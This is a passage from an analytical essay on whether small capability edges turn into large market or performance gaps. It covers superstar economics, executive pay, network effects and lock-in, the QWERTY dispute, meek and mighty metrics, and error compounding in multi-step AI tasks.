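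| e | A's audience relative to B's | A's revenue relative to B's | Amplification exponent, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 18 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 11.6 | 50 |

A's talent is the same in every row. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) describes how technology moved music and theatre down this table. When singers and actors could perform only in person, even the best could reach only a limited number of people, so performers at every level of talent found audiences. Recordings and films let everyone see or hear the best performers cheaply.

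ArtsJournal's *the superstar economy* (2014) argues that earnings are less skewed in modern dance than in recorded music, because modern dance has no significant market for videos and plays only in small venues. Sport resembles recorded music, because broadcasts reach millions and spectators largely agree on which teams are best.

### Taking every sale for a small profit

Rosen's model has many sellers who take the going price of quality as given. With only two sellers, competition can leave the winner with all the customers but very little profit.

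Suppose A can make a product for 98 a unit and B can make an identical one for 100, and 1,000 customers each buy one unit from whichever firm is cheaper. B loses money if it charges less than 100, so A charges a fraction less than 100 and takes every sale. A's revenue is almost 100,000 and its profit is almost 2,000, while B gets nothing. A has the whole market but earns only about 2 per unit. If A spent 3,000 to get its unit cost down to 98, it has lost about 1,000 overall.

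A also has little power over its customers, because they will go to B if A charges more than 100. That protection depends on how easily B can return to the market. If B has closed its factory and reopening it would cost 10,000, A can charge 110 without making B's return worthwhile. A can charge even more if B expects it to cut its price again once the factory reopens.

A small edge in quality has a similar effect. Adler retells an example from the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, with two artists and two listeners. Each listener values the better artist's work at $2 and the other's at $1. Without copying, each artist serves one listener and charges the full value. Once copying is free, the better artist can serve both listeners, but competition holds her price to $1 each. If she charged $1.50, her rival could charge 25 cents and offer the listeners a better deal. The better artist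 therefore earns $2, as before, while the weaker artist's earnings fall from $1 to nothing.

That result depends on the small size of the market. If A's work is worth 105 to every buyer and B's is worth 100, A can charge 105 while it is scarce but only 5 once both artists can copy freely. A therefore gains from copying only if its audience grows more than 21-fold. If A's edge is 1 per cent, the audience has to grow more than 101-fold. The audience of a singer who used to fill a hall and now sells to millions has easily grown that much, but that of a specialist supplier with a few dozen possible customers can't.

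Adler concludes that, under Rosen's theory, a star becomes both extremely popular and extremely rich only if she is better than her rivals but not far better. If she is far better, she usually earns most by charging a high price and selling to only part of the public. If several artists are equally good, one of them still serves the whole market, because the cost per recording falls as sales rise. But the others compete so fiercely to replace her that she earns no more than the poorest of them could earn in another job.

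Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. He also finds that a few firms can take most of a market's earnings even when Rosen's conditions don't hold, so a concentrated market does not prove that Rosen's mechanism is the cause.

### Chief executives

A company can't copy its chief executive, but one executive's decisions affect the whole company, so the same small improvement in judgement is worth more money in a larger company. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) uses this to estimate how much top American executives differ in talent.

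In this model, a better executive raises a company's value by the same percentage whatever the company's size. The largest company gains the most money from that percentage, so it outbids the others for the best executive, the second-largest company gets the second best, and so on. The difference in pay between two neighbours in this ranking equals the extra value that the better one adds to the company that hires them. Adding up these differences from the bottom of the ranking gives each executive's pay. Researchers can also calculate talent from pay and company value, so they don't have to measure it directly.

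In 2004 the median pay of the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million, and the 250th-largest company was worth $25 billion. With the values that Gabaix and Landier chose for their model, replacing executive number 250 with number 1 for a year, at no extra salary, would raise that company's value by

0.5 × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million / $25 billion = 0.016 per cent,

or about $4 million. In the same model, pay falls with the cube root of rank, so number 1 earns 6.3 times as much as number 250, or about $53 million. The company won't pay an extra $44 million for a gain of $4 million, but a much larger company will.

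The sixfold ratio relies on the extreme end of a smooth curve, where the model values the largest company at 250 times company number 250, or $6.25 trillion. That is several times the value of any American company at the time. Gabaix and Landier also offer a rougher argument that does not depend on the curve. If company number 250 declines to hire someone who would cost $25 million more, that person must be worth less than an extra $25 million to it, which is 0.1 per cent of its value.

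Both calculations assume that boards pay what they think an executive is worth, which critics of executive pay dispute. If executives can influence their own pay, a large difference in pay is weak evidence of a difference in talent. Gabaix and Landier found that companies paid about 11 per cent more when their governance score was two standard deviations worse. That effect is small compared with the differences in pay they were explaining, though they call the score a noisy measure. They also note that boards can only estimate talent from noisy signals such as past results, and that true talent surely varies more than these estimates do.

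The amplification exponent here depends heavily on how we measure capability. If we measure it by what the same company would be worth under each executive, the ratio is 1.00016, and producing a pay ratio of 6.3 takes an exponent of about 11,000. But most of that value would exist whoever was in charge. Counting only the value the executive creates would make the edge larger and the exponent smaller.

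The historical evidence is mainly about whether chief executives' pay follows company size. The average value of the 500 largest American companies rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did chief executives' pay. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that company value fell by 17 per cent and pay by 28 per cent between 2007 and 2009, and that they rose by 19 and 22 per cent respectively over the next two years. The model fits some other periods and countries less well. American executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese pay did not keep up with the rise in company values during the 1980s. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies in both cases may have promoted their own managers instead of bidding for outsiders. Even where pay follows company size, this does not directly show that differences in talent are tiny.

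### Whether the winner is better

Rosen assumed that stars are more talented than their rivals. Adler argued in 1985 that many artists have enough talent to be stars, and that luck can decide which of them succeeds.

In his theory, people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the artist's work. They learn by listening, reading and talking to friends, all of which are easier when the artist is popular. Suppose several artists are equally talented and listeners at first choose among them at random. If one artist happens to attract slightly more listeners, the next listeners find that artist more attractive, and the lead keeps growing. An equally good rival can't win these listeners over by charging slightly less, because a lower price doesn't give them more people to discuss the music with.

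The amplification formula can't describe this outcome, because two equally talented artists have a capability ratio of 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. The whole gap comes from chance and from listeners' preference for popular artists. Yet the star will probably seem better, since people know the star's work well and the rival's hardly at all. Adler calls the result a hierarchy of "pseudo-talent".

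Borghans and Groot objected that equally talented artists would all spend money on promotion, which would use up the star's income. Adler replied that each artist spends little when the chance of success is small. If 50 artists compete for a prize of 100, each has a 2 per cent chance and will spend at most 2, so the winner keeps 98 even if the artists spend 100 between them.

Evidence from real markets has not settled the dispute. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that differences in quality were far larger than differences in record sales, the opposite of what Rosen's theory predicts. Günther Schulze answered that harmonic quality may be the wrong measure for rock or folk singers. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that success among musicians follows the distribution expected if each sale makes the next more likely. Schulze replied that choices based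 on talent could produce the same distribution.

Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found cleaner evidence of luck in the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, where the organisers assign the order of performance at random. The order affected the results, and pianists who did well in the competition had more success afterwards. Some of that later success was therefore probably due to a lucky place in the order rather than talent.

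### The Music Lab experiment

A real market runs only once, so nobody can see whether its winner would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download them.

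The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the social condition into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition.

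In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the social condition saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity more noticeable.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent condition, and the inequality was greater in the second version. Results were also less predictable in the social worlds. A song's share of downloads differed more between two social worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and the differences between social worlds were larger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market share varied most for the best songs, while rank varied most for songs of medium quality.

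Salganik and colleagues conclude that Rosen's explanation of inequality is incomplete. Rewards rose more steeply with quality in groups where participants could see what others had chosen, although the songs were the same. An observer who saw only one such group would therefore tend to overestimate how much better the winning song was.

The researchers measured quality by popularity among their participants, so the results don't show whether the winners were better by any other standard. The songs were free, so no band could compete on price. Some of the extra inequality in the second version may have come from the order of the list, since people might try the songs at the top regardless of their download counts. On the other hand, the researchers expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and media attention.

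*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment, tested whether false popularity can become real. The researchers showed 12,207 participants inverted download counts, so that unpopular songs seemed popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. Early luck can therefore make a mediocre product much more popular, though quality still has some influence.

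### What stops one seller from taking everything

Varied tastes weaken the mechanism because buyers no longer agree on which product is best. Suppose buyers value A's product 5 more than B's on average, but individual tastes shift that difference by anything from −20 to +20, with every value equally common. At equal prices, A attracts 62.5 per cent of buyers. If copies cost nothing and each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price, A charges about 21.7 and B about 18.3, and A's share falls to 54 per cent. A then earns 11.7 per buyer in the market and B earns 8.4. If all buyers valued A's product exactly 5 more, A would serve the whole market but earn only 5 per buyer, less than half what it earns when tastes vary.

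Limited capacity has a similar effect. In the earlier example of firms with unit costs of 98 and 100, suppose A can make only 600 units and the 1,000 customers will pay up to 130. B can charge 130 to the 400 customers A can't serve, for a profit of 12,000. B will never charge less than 112, because below that price it would earn less than 12,000 even if it sold to all 1,000 customers. A can therefore charge just under 112 without being undercut, sell all 600 units and make about 8,400, compared with 2,000 when it could supply everyone. Even products that are easy to copy can face capacity limits. AI models, for example, need computing hardware for every answer they produce.

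Cheap copying also stops favouring A if rivals can copy its product just as cheaply. If B can make an exact copy at the same unit cost, competition pushes the price down to that cost, and A can't recover what it spent on development. An imperfect copy still reduces the premium A can charge. If A's product is worth 105 and B improves its own from 100 to 103 by imitation, that premium falls from 5 to 2.

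Copyrights and patents prevent this by giving one party the exclusive right to copy. Where the law is weak or imitation is hard to prove, as it may be between AI laboratories, A's design can take over the market while A earns almost nothing from it.

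## Switching costs and network effects

Buyers in the markets described so far switched to a better product as soon as one appeared. In many other markets, buyers keep the old one because switching is expensive or because the people they deal with use the old one too.

A *switching cost* is what a buyer gives up by changing sellers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to investments that work with only one seller, such as equipment, a business relationship or the time spent learning a program. Some switching costs are contractual, as when an airline rewards passengers for flying with it again.

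A product has a *network effect* when it becomes more valuable as more people use it. The effect is direct when users deal with each other, as on a telephone network, and indirect when a large number of users attracts something else they want, such as software written for their type of computer.

Switching costs and network effects both depend on users' past choices, so they preserve old leads. They can enlarge a contestant's small capability edge if it already has most of the users, but can just as easily block that edge if a rival has them.

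### When a better product is worth the move

Suppose B's product is worth 5 more per year than A's, and a user of A must pay 20 to switch. Switching is worthwhile only if the user expects to keep B's product for more than four years. If the user discounts future benefits by 10 per cent a year, that rises to more than five years. At 25 per cent a year, the user never comes out ahead, because even a permanent gain of 5 a year is worth only 20 today.

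The user also has to expect B's edge to last. If A is likely to catch up within a year, switching gains the user 5 and costs 20. Rapid progress can therefore make existing users less willing to switch for a small lead, even though it gives them better products to choose from.

New users have no such investment to protect. Suppose everyone starts with A, and each year a fifth of users leave the market and are replaced by newcomers who all choose B. B then has 20 per cent of users after one year, 49 per cent after three and 67 per cent after five, without anyone switching. An edge can win the market this way if it lasts long enough for newcomers to replace existing users.

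Switching costs matter more than quality for what a firm can charge its existing customers. If switching from firm A to firm B costs a customer 20, then in the last year that the customer buys, A can charge up to 25 more than B when A's product is worth 5 more, and up to 15 more when it is worth 5 less.

Switching costs are hard to observe, but the estimates that Farrell and Klemperer collect are often large. Matthew Shum estimated that households behaved as if switching brands of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Another study put the cost of moving a loan to another bank in Norway at about 4 per cent of the loan. Most such studies assume that customers ignore the future when they choose, so the figures are rough.

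### Paying for customers early

Firms will compete to acquire customers if they expect to profit from them later. Farrell and Klemperer explain this with a model of two firms and one customer, who buys once in each of two years. Suppose each firm's cost is 100 a year and the switching cost is 20. In the second year, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under 120. Both firms foresee this profit of 20, so they bid the first year's price down to 80. The customer pays 200 over the two years, the same as without switching costs, and neither firm makes a profit.

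Now suppose A has a small edge, with a cost of 98 a year. A customer who looks ahead compares the two-year totals, so A can win by charging 80 and then 120. That earns A 4, which is its cost advantage of 2 in each year, so the switching cost adds nothing to its profit. If the customer looks only at the first year's price, A can charge 82 and earn 6.

An edge that appears after the customer has chosen is worth much less. Suppose A wins the customer, and B then cuts its own cost to 90. A, whose cost is 98, can still keep the customer by charging just under 110. B's advantage of 8 forces A to lower its price but doesn't win B the sale. B would have to get its cost below 78 to take the customer.

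Early discounts may not compete away all the later profit. A very low introductory price can attract people who never buy again, and firms may spend money on advertising instead of discounts. Klemperer's *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987) also shows that customers respond less to a low first price if they know that a firm with a larger market share will charge more later. Prices may then be higher, both early and later, than they would be without switching costs.

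In *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer (1992) extend the analysis to a market where customers arrive and leave in every period, and also find that switching costs raise prices and profits. Farrell and Klemperer think this outcome is more likely in general, though they knew of no convincing evidence apart from a laboratory experiment that supported it.

A market leader can earn higher profits and still lose market share. If a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, a discount costs it more when it has many old customers. The larger firm therefore tends to charge more and win fewer new customers. In Beggs and Klemperer's model, the gap between a firm's market share and its long-run level shrinks by more than half each period. If the long-run split is even, a firm that starts with 80 per cent of the market has less than 65 per cent after one period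 and less than 58 per cent after two.

This tendency can reverse if the larger firm also has lower costs, since it may then undercut its rival and drive that rival out of the market. But switching costs alone make a large market share profitable without making it grow.

### How a network tips

Suppose a product's network is worth 50 times its share of users to a new user. If A has 60 per cent of users and B has 40, A's network is worth 30 and B's is worth 20. A's advantage of 10 outweighs a quality edge of 5 for B. In the table, B's value includes that edge.

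| Split a new user expects, A to B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 50 | 5 | A |
| 60 to 40 | 30 | 25 | A |
| 56 to 44 | 28 | 27 | A |
| 54 to 46 | 27 | 28 | B |
| 50 to 50 | 25 | 30 | B |
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 55 | B |

Users choose B over A if they expect B to get more than 45 per cent of the market. If all users choose at the same time, they all choose A when they expect B to get 44 per cent, and all choose B when they expect it to get 46 per cent. A difference of two percentage points in expectations therefore decides which product takes the whole market, even though the quality of both products stays the same.

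Once everyone uses A, each user would gain 5 if they all moved to B together, but a user who moved alone would give up a product worth 50 for one worth 5. If users instead expect an even split at the start, everyone chooses B because it is worth 5 more to them.

A firm can even win buyers because it is able to make a better product, without ever making it. Farrell and Klemperer describe a firm that everyone knows could make the best product. Buyers expect that it could recapture the market after losing any one group of customers, so they may all rationally buy from it now. The firm then has little reason to improve its product or cut its price.

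Differences in taste can stop the market from tipping completely. Suppose individual tastes shift the value of B relative to A by anything from −60 to +60, with every value equally common. At equal prices, B's edge of 5 would give it 54 per cent of users without a network effect. With the network effect, B's share settles at 75 per cent, because each extra user makes B more attractive to others who slightly preferred A.

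Compatibility removes the network advantage. If users of A and B can deal with each other freely, the network is worth 50 on either product, so users choose B for its higher quality. Farrell and Klemperer note that large firms may prefer incompatible products for this reason.

### Arthur's model

Users often choose one after another, so chance can affect the options later users face. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the simplest version, two types of adopter arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. One type naturally prefers A and the other prefers B.

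Suppose some people prefer technology A and others prefer B. Each person values their favourite 10 more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. At first, people choose their favourite. If either technology happens to get 11 adopters ahead, its lead is worth more than anyone's preference for the other, so everyone chooses it from then on.

With both types equally common, A's lead goes up or down by one at random until one technology is 11 ahead. This is the gambler's ruin again, with 11 units on each side, and it takes 121 choices on average. The two technologies are equally good, and each wins half the time.

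An edge in quality shifts these thresholds. If A is worth 5 more to everyone, people who prefer B now prefer it by only 5 and will choose A once it is 6 ahead. People who prefer A now prefer it by 15, so they will choose B only once it is 16 ahead. A's chance of winning is therefore 16/22, or 73 per cent. With an edge of 1, it is only 55 per cent. The winner gets every later adopter in both cases, but a small edge only slightly raises A's chance of being the winner.

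Arthur concludes that the technology a market settles on may not be efficient, and that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict which one will win. Expectations may make the problem worse, because people who expect a technology to win have another reason to adopt it early.

The thresholds exist because the benefits of adoption grow without limit. A weaker kind of feedback can leave both technologies in use. Suppose an urn holds one red and one white ball, and each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

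The calculation also leaves out owners who can set prices. A firm that owned the better technology could pay early users to choose it and recover the money later. Farrell and Klemperer argue that such payments can cancel the power of early adopters if the firm expects its later advantage to be profitable and can afford the discounts now.

### The QWERTY dispute

The standard example of an inferior winner is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to reduce jams, and Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rivals with other keyboards soon appeared.

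David thinks touch typing helped QWERTY become the standard. Typists had to memorise a layout, and the method was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Retraining people was expensive, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival makers began to offer QWERTY. In David's view, expectations may have turned a "very slender" early lead into a permanent standard.

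He calls that standard "the wrong system", relying partly on wartime US Navy experiments. They appeared to show that typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and in a popular version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In the Navy study, 14 typists who moved to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the study measured the two groups' progress differently, in a way that understated the QWERTY group's gain. Earle Strong, a later researcher, reported that Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

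Strong's study for the US government in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of many typing contests in the 1880s, some with fast performances on other keyboards, so QWERTY had faced real competition.

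Strong's results are better evidence against retraining than against Dvorak's layout, because his typists already had years of QWERTY habits. The study also had only 20 typists. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, defends David's general argument and notes that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster.

An edge of that size could easily fail to spread. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5 per cent faster, the typist needs about 2,100 hours of typing to recover the time. If the gain is 2.3 per cent, it takes about 4,400 hours. David points out that employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

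Liebowitz and Margolis observe that few people adopted Dvorak even after computers let them change layouts at almost no cost. But typists who switched still had to relearn how to type, so this is weak evidence about which layout is better for a beginner.

The evidence is consistent with Dvorak being slightly better than QWERTY but kept out by switching costs, or with it being no better. It does not support the claim that QWERTY shut out a vastly better keyboard. David's explanation of why manufacturers converged on one layout can be right in either case, because users gain from a common standard even when the alternatives are equally good.

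Laboratory evidence partly supports the sceptics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of participants staying with an inferior product in their 2009 experiments. Coordinating a switch is probably harder in a market with millions of users.

### Using several suppliers at once

Users can weaken both effects by using more than one supplier. Someone who has already learned two programs, or set up software to work with two AI models, can move work to whichever becomes slightly better. An edge of 5 is then enough to win that work, even if it lasts only briefly.

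A second supplier can be worth having even if the customer rarely buys from it. In the two-year example, the existing supplier could charge 120 because leaving cost the customer 20. If the customer had already set up an account with the other firm, the supplier could not keep its price above 100. Farrell and Klemperer cite work by Tracy Lewis and Huseyin Yildirim showing that customers may switch partly to create competition for their future business.

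The effect on networks depends on how many people use both products. Suppose A has 60 of 100 users and B has the other 40. If 20 of A's users join B while still using A, each product reaches 60 people. A's network advantage of 10 disappears, so B's quality edge of 5 is enough to attract a new user.

Joining both can mean paying for a second subscription or keeping two systems up to date. Suppliers can also discourage it with loyalty discounts or bundles. If a customer would lose a discount of 10 by giving B part of its business, B's edge of 5 is again too small, even if the customer already knows how to use both products.

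## Tasks that saturate and tasks made of many steps

The same difference in ability can be hard to notice on one task and produce a large gap in results on another. Suppose A answers 99 per cent of questions correctly and B answers 98 per cent. On a short quiz, few people could tell them apart. But if a job consists of 100 such questions and one wrong answer ruins it, A completes 37 per cent of jobs and B only 13 per cent.

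The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on hacking exercises of graded difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every leading model has solved all the basic exercises since at least February 2026. On the expert exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 52 per cent. The basic exercises were saturated, so their results alone would have made the two models look equally good.

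### Why a fixed budget can catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer that raises its spending on AI training every year with one whose budget stays fixed. It measures their *effective compute*, the amount of calculation a budget buys, adjusted for better algorithms. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both developers, and multiply the effective compute of the fixed budget by 3.9 each year. The leading developer also raises its spending 3.6-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

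Their main measure of performance is loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. With C as effective compute, counted in arithmetic operations,

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

No amount of compute reduces the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above 1.7, which we can call the avoidable loss. The table starts both developers at $1,000, as Gundlach and colleagues do.

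| Years | Leader's spending relative to the fixed budget | Leader's advantage in loss | Ratio of avoidable losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 7.2 |

The leader's advantage peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove. After ten years it spends 340,000 times as much as its rival, but its advantage is smaller than it was after one year. However, the ratio of the rival's avoidable loss to the leader's, shown in the last column, keeps growing, so the leader is still pulling away if that ratio is what matters.

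The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

Scores on standard tests follow a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and find that the leader's advantage is small at first, then large, then small again. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the advantage lasts longer.

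The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in scores between the best cheap-to-run models and the best models overall had narrowed. When they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive. They also doubt that their argument covers models that learn from material other than human text, or competitive settings, where an opponent can look for situations that its rival handles badly.

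### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out which measures of performance lead to convergence. Let P(C) be a model's score when its developer has effective compute C. They assume that the score changes smoothly and that more compute never lowers it. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. One multiplies it by a each year and the other by a larger factor, b. After t years, the gap between their scores is

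P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀).

A metric is *meek* if this gap shrinks to zero over time for every starting point and every pair of growth factors above 1, and *mighty* otherwise.

Their first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek. Neither score ever falls, and both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same ceiling.

A metric without a ceiling can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. The boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of b^t × C₀ is t log b + log C₀, so after many years the ratio of the two developers' logarithms is close to log b / log a. Taking logarithms again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. A metric without a ceiling is therefore meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. (The theorem also requires its growth to be reasonably regular.)

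The table uses the growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues, 14-fold and 3.9-fold a year, and natural logarithms.

| Score as a function of compute | Long-run gap | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Shrinks to zero | Meek |
| Square root of log log C | Shrinks to zero, though both scores rise for ever | Meek |
| log log C | Settles at 0.66 | Mighty |
| log C | Grows by 1.27 every year | Mighty |
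| C^0.155 | Grows faster every year | Mighty |

A developer with 10^20 operations would need about 10^54 to raise log log C by 1. Few useful measures are likely to keep rising more slowly than that, so in practice a metric's type depends mostly on whether it has a ceiling.

### Chess and time horizons

The same capability can have both a meek and a mighty metric. For example, a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their Bradley-Terry strength. A player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which is the ratio rule with an exponent of 1.

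Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1 and two chess engines have strengths of 1,000 and 10,000. If we ignore draws, the engines beat the champion 99.9 and 99.99 per cent of the time, a difference that hardly anyone would notice. But when they play each other, the stronger engine wins 91 per cent of games.

Win rate against humans is a meek measure because it has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Playing strength has no ceiling unless the players approach perfect play or draw too often. They cite studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which strength rose as a power of training compute. The exponent in that relationship is an amplification exponent, with compute as the scale.

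They make a similar comparison with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They assume that a leading model and a fixed-budget model start level in March 2023 and that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months. With their constants, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks is widest after about three and a half years, when the leader succeeds 83 per cent of the time and the fixed-budget model 49 per cent. After ten years the rates are 99.97 and 97 per cent, although by then the leader's time horizon is about 14,000 hours and the fixed-budget model's is 67.

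These are illustrations, not forecasts. METR's results since late 2024 imply a doubling time of about four months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so each stage might come sooner.

A metric is mighty if the gap between leader and rival persists, even if that gap grows much more slowly than the difference in compute. A mighty metric can therefore still damp an edge. After ten years in this example, the leader has 59,000 times as much effective compute as its rival but completes tasks about 210 times as long, which gives an amplification exponent of about 0.5.

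### When every step has to succeed

Many tasks have steps that must all go right. If a model completes each step with probability p and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. The table compares model A, which is 99 per cent reliable per step, with model B, which is 98 per cent.

| Steps | A succeeds | B succeeds | Difference in points | A's rate divided by B's |
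|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 25 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0.7 | 160 |

The ratio of success rates over n steps is (0.99/0.98)^n, which is the amplification formula with n as the exponent. The difference in percentage points is greatest at 69 steps and shrinks toward zero on much longer tasks, because both models nearly always fail.

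Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, s. The answer is

length = log(s) / log(p).

When s is one half, A can manage about 69 steps and B about 34. A's tasks are twice as long because A makes half as many errors, and the ratio stays at about 2 whatever success rate we choose. Comparing task lengths therefore makes A look twice as good as B, while comparing success over 500 steps makes it look 160 times as good.

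Small gains in per-step reliability allow much longer tasks when reliability is already near 100 per cent. Raising it from 90 to 91 per cent lengthens the task a model can complete half the time by about 12 per cent, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent doubles that length. Two further doublings require 99.5 and then 99.75 per cent. On a single-step test, these shrinking gains would look like slowing progress, even though each one doubles the length of task the model can complete.

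Checking the work along the way removes most of A's advantage. Suppose someone can detect errors and have the model repeat the faulty part. If they check after every step, A has to carry out about 101 steps to finish a 100-step job and B 102. If they check after every ten steps, A has to carry out about 111 and B 122. If they can check only the finished job, A has to carry out about 270 and B 750. A buyer who can frequently check the work has little reason to pay extra for A.

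Scoring rules can have a similar effect. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to put the shuffled steps of everyday procedures back in order. Gemini 3 Flash, at its more predictable setting, got the whole order right for 58.7 per cent of procedures, compared with 51.8 per cent for Command A Reasoning. When the same answers were given partial credit for nearly correct orders, Command A Reasoning was slightly ahead, with 74.1 to Gemini's 73.4.

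### An experiment with running sums

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task when each step is easy. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own.

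The first test covered seven models of different sizes, which had to answer without reasoning in writing first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. If the error rate were constant, that would mean about 95.5 per cent reliability per step. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

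The error rate rose as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the conversation explained part of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when it sees its own earlier ones.

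Larger models still showed self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when the whole history was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the researchers removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

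In another test, each model received all the words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be 99.99 per cent reliable per step and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95 per cent, so an edge of 0.04 percentage points would explain a fivefold difference in length.

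Those models date from 2025, and the researchers ran the leading ones only 20 to 50 times each. An ordinary program could also add the numbers without error. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic tests and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they classified them by eye.

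### Whether errors are independent

The simple formula assumes that any error ruins the task and that errors are independent. The ability to repair errors can shrink or reverse A's lead. Suppose A and B both notice and repair nine errors in ten. Over 100 steps, A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and B 82 per cent, instead of 37 and 13. If only B can repair its errors, B succeeds 82 per cent of the time and A 37 per cent, even though A makes half as many errors.

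Current AI agents seem to recover poorly from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects evidence from several studies. In one, agents repeated the same tasks, and after one tool call departed from the usual course, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. In another, with 2,518 recorded runs, agents rarely caught their own errors.

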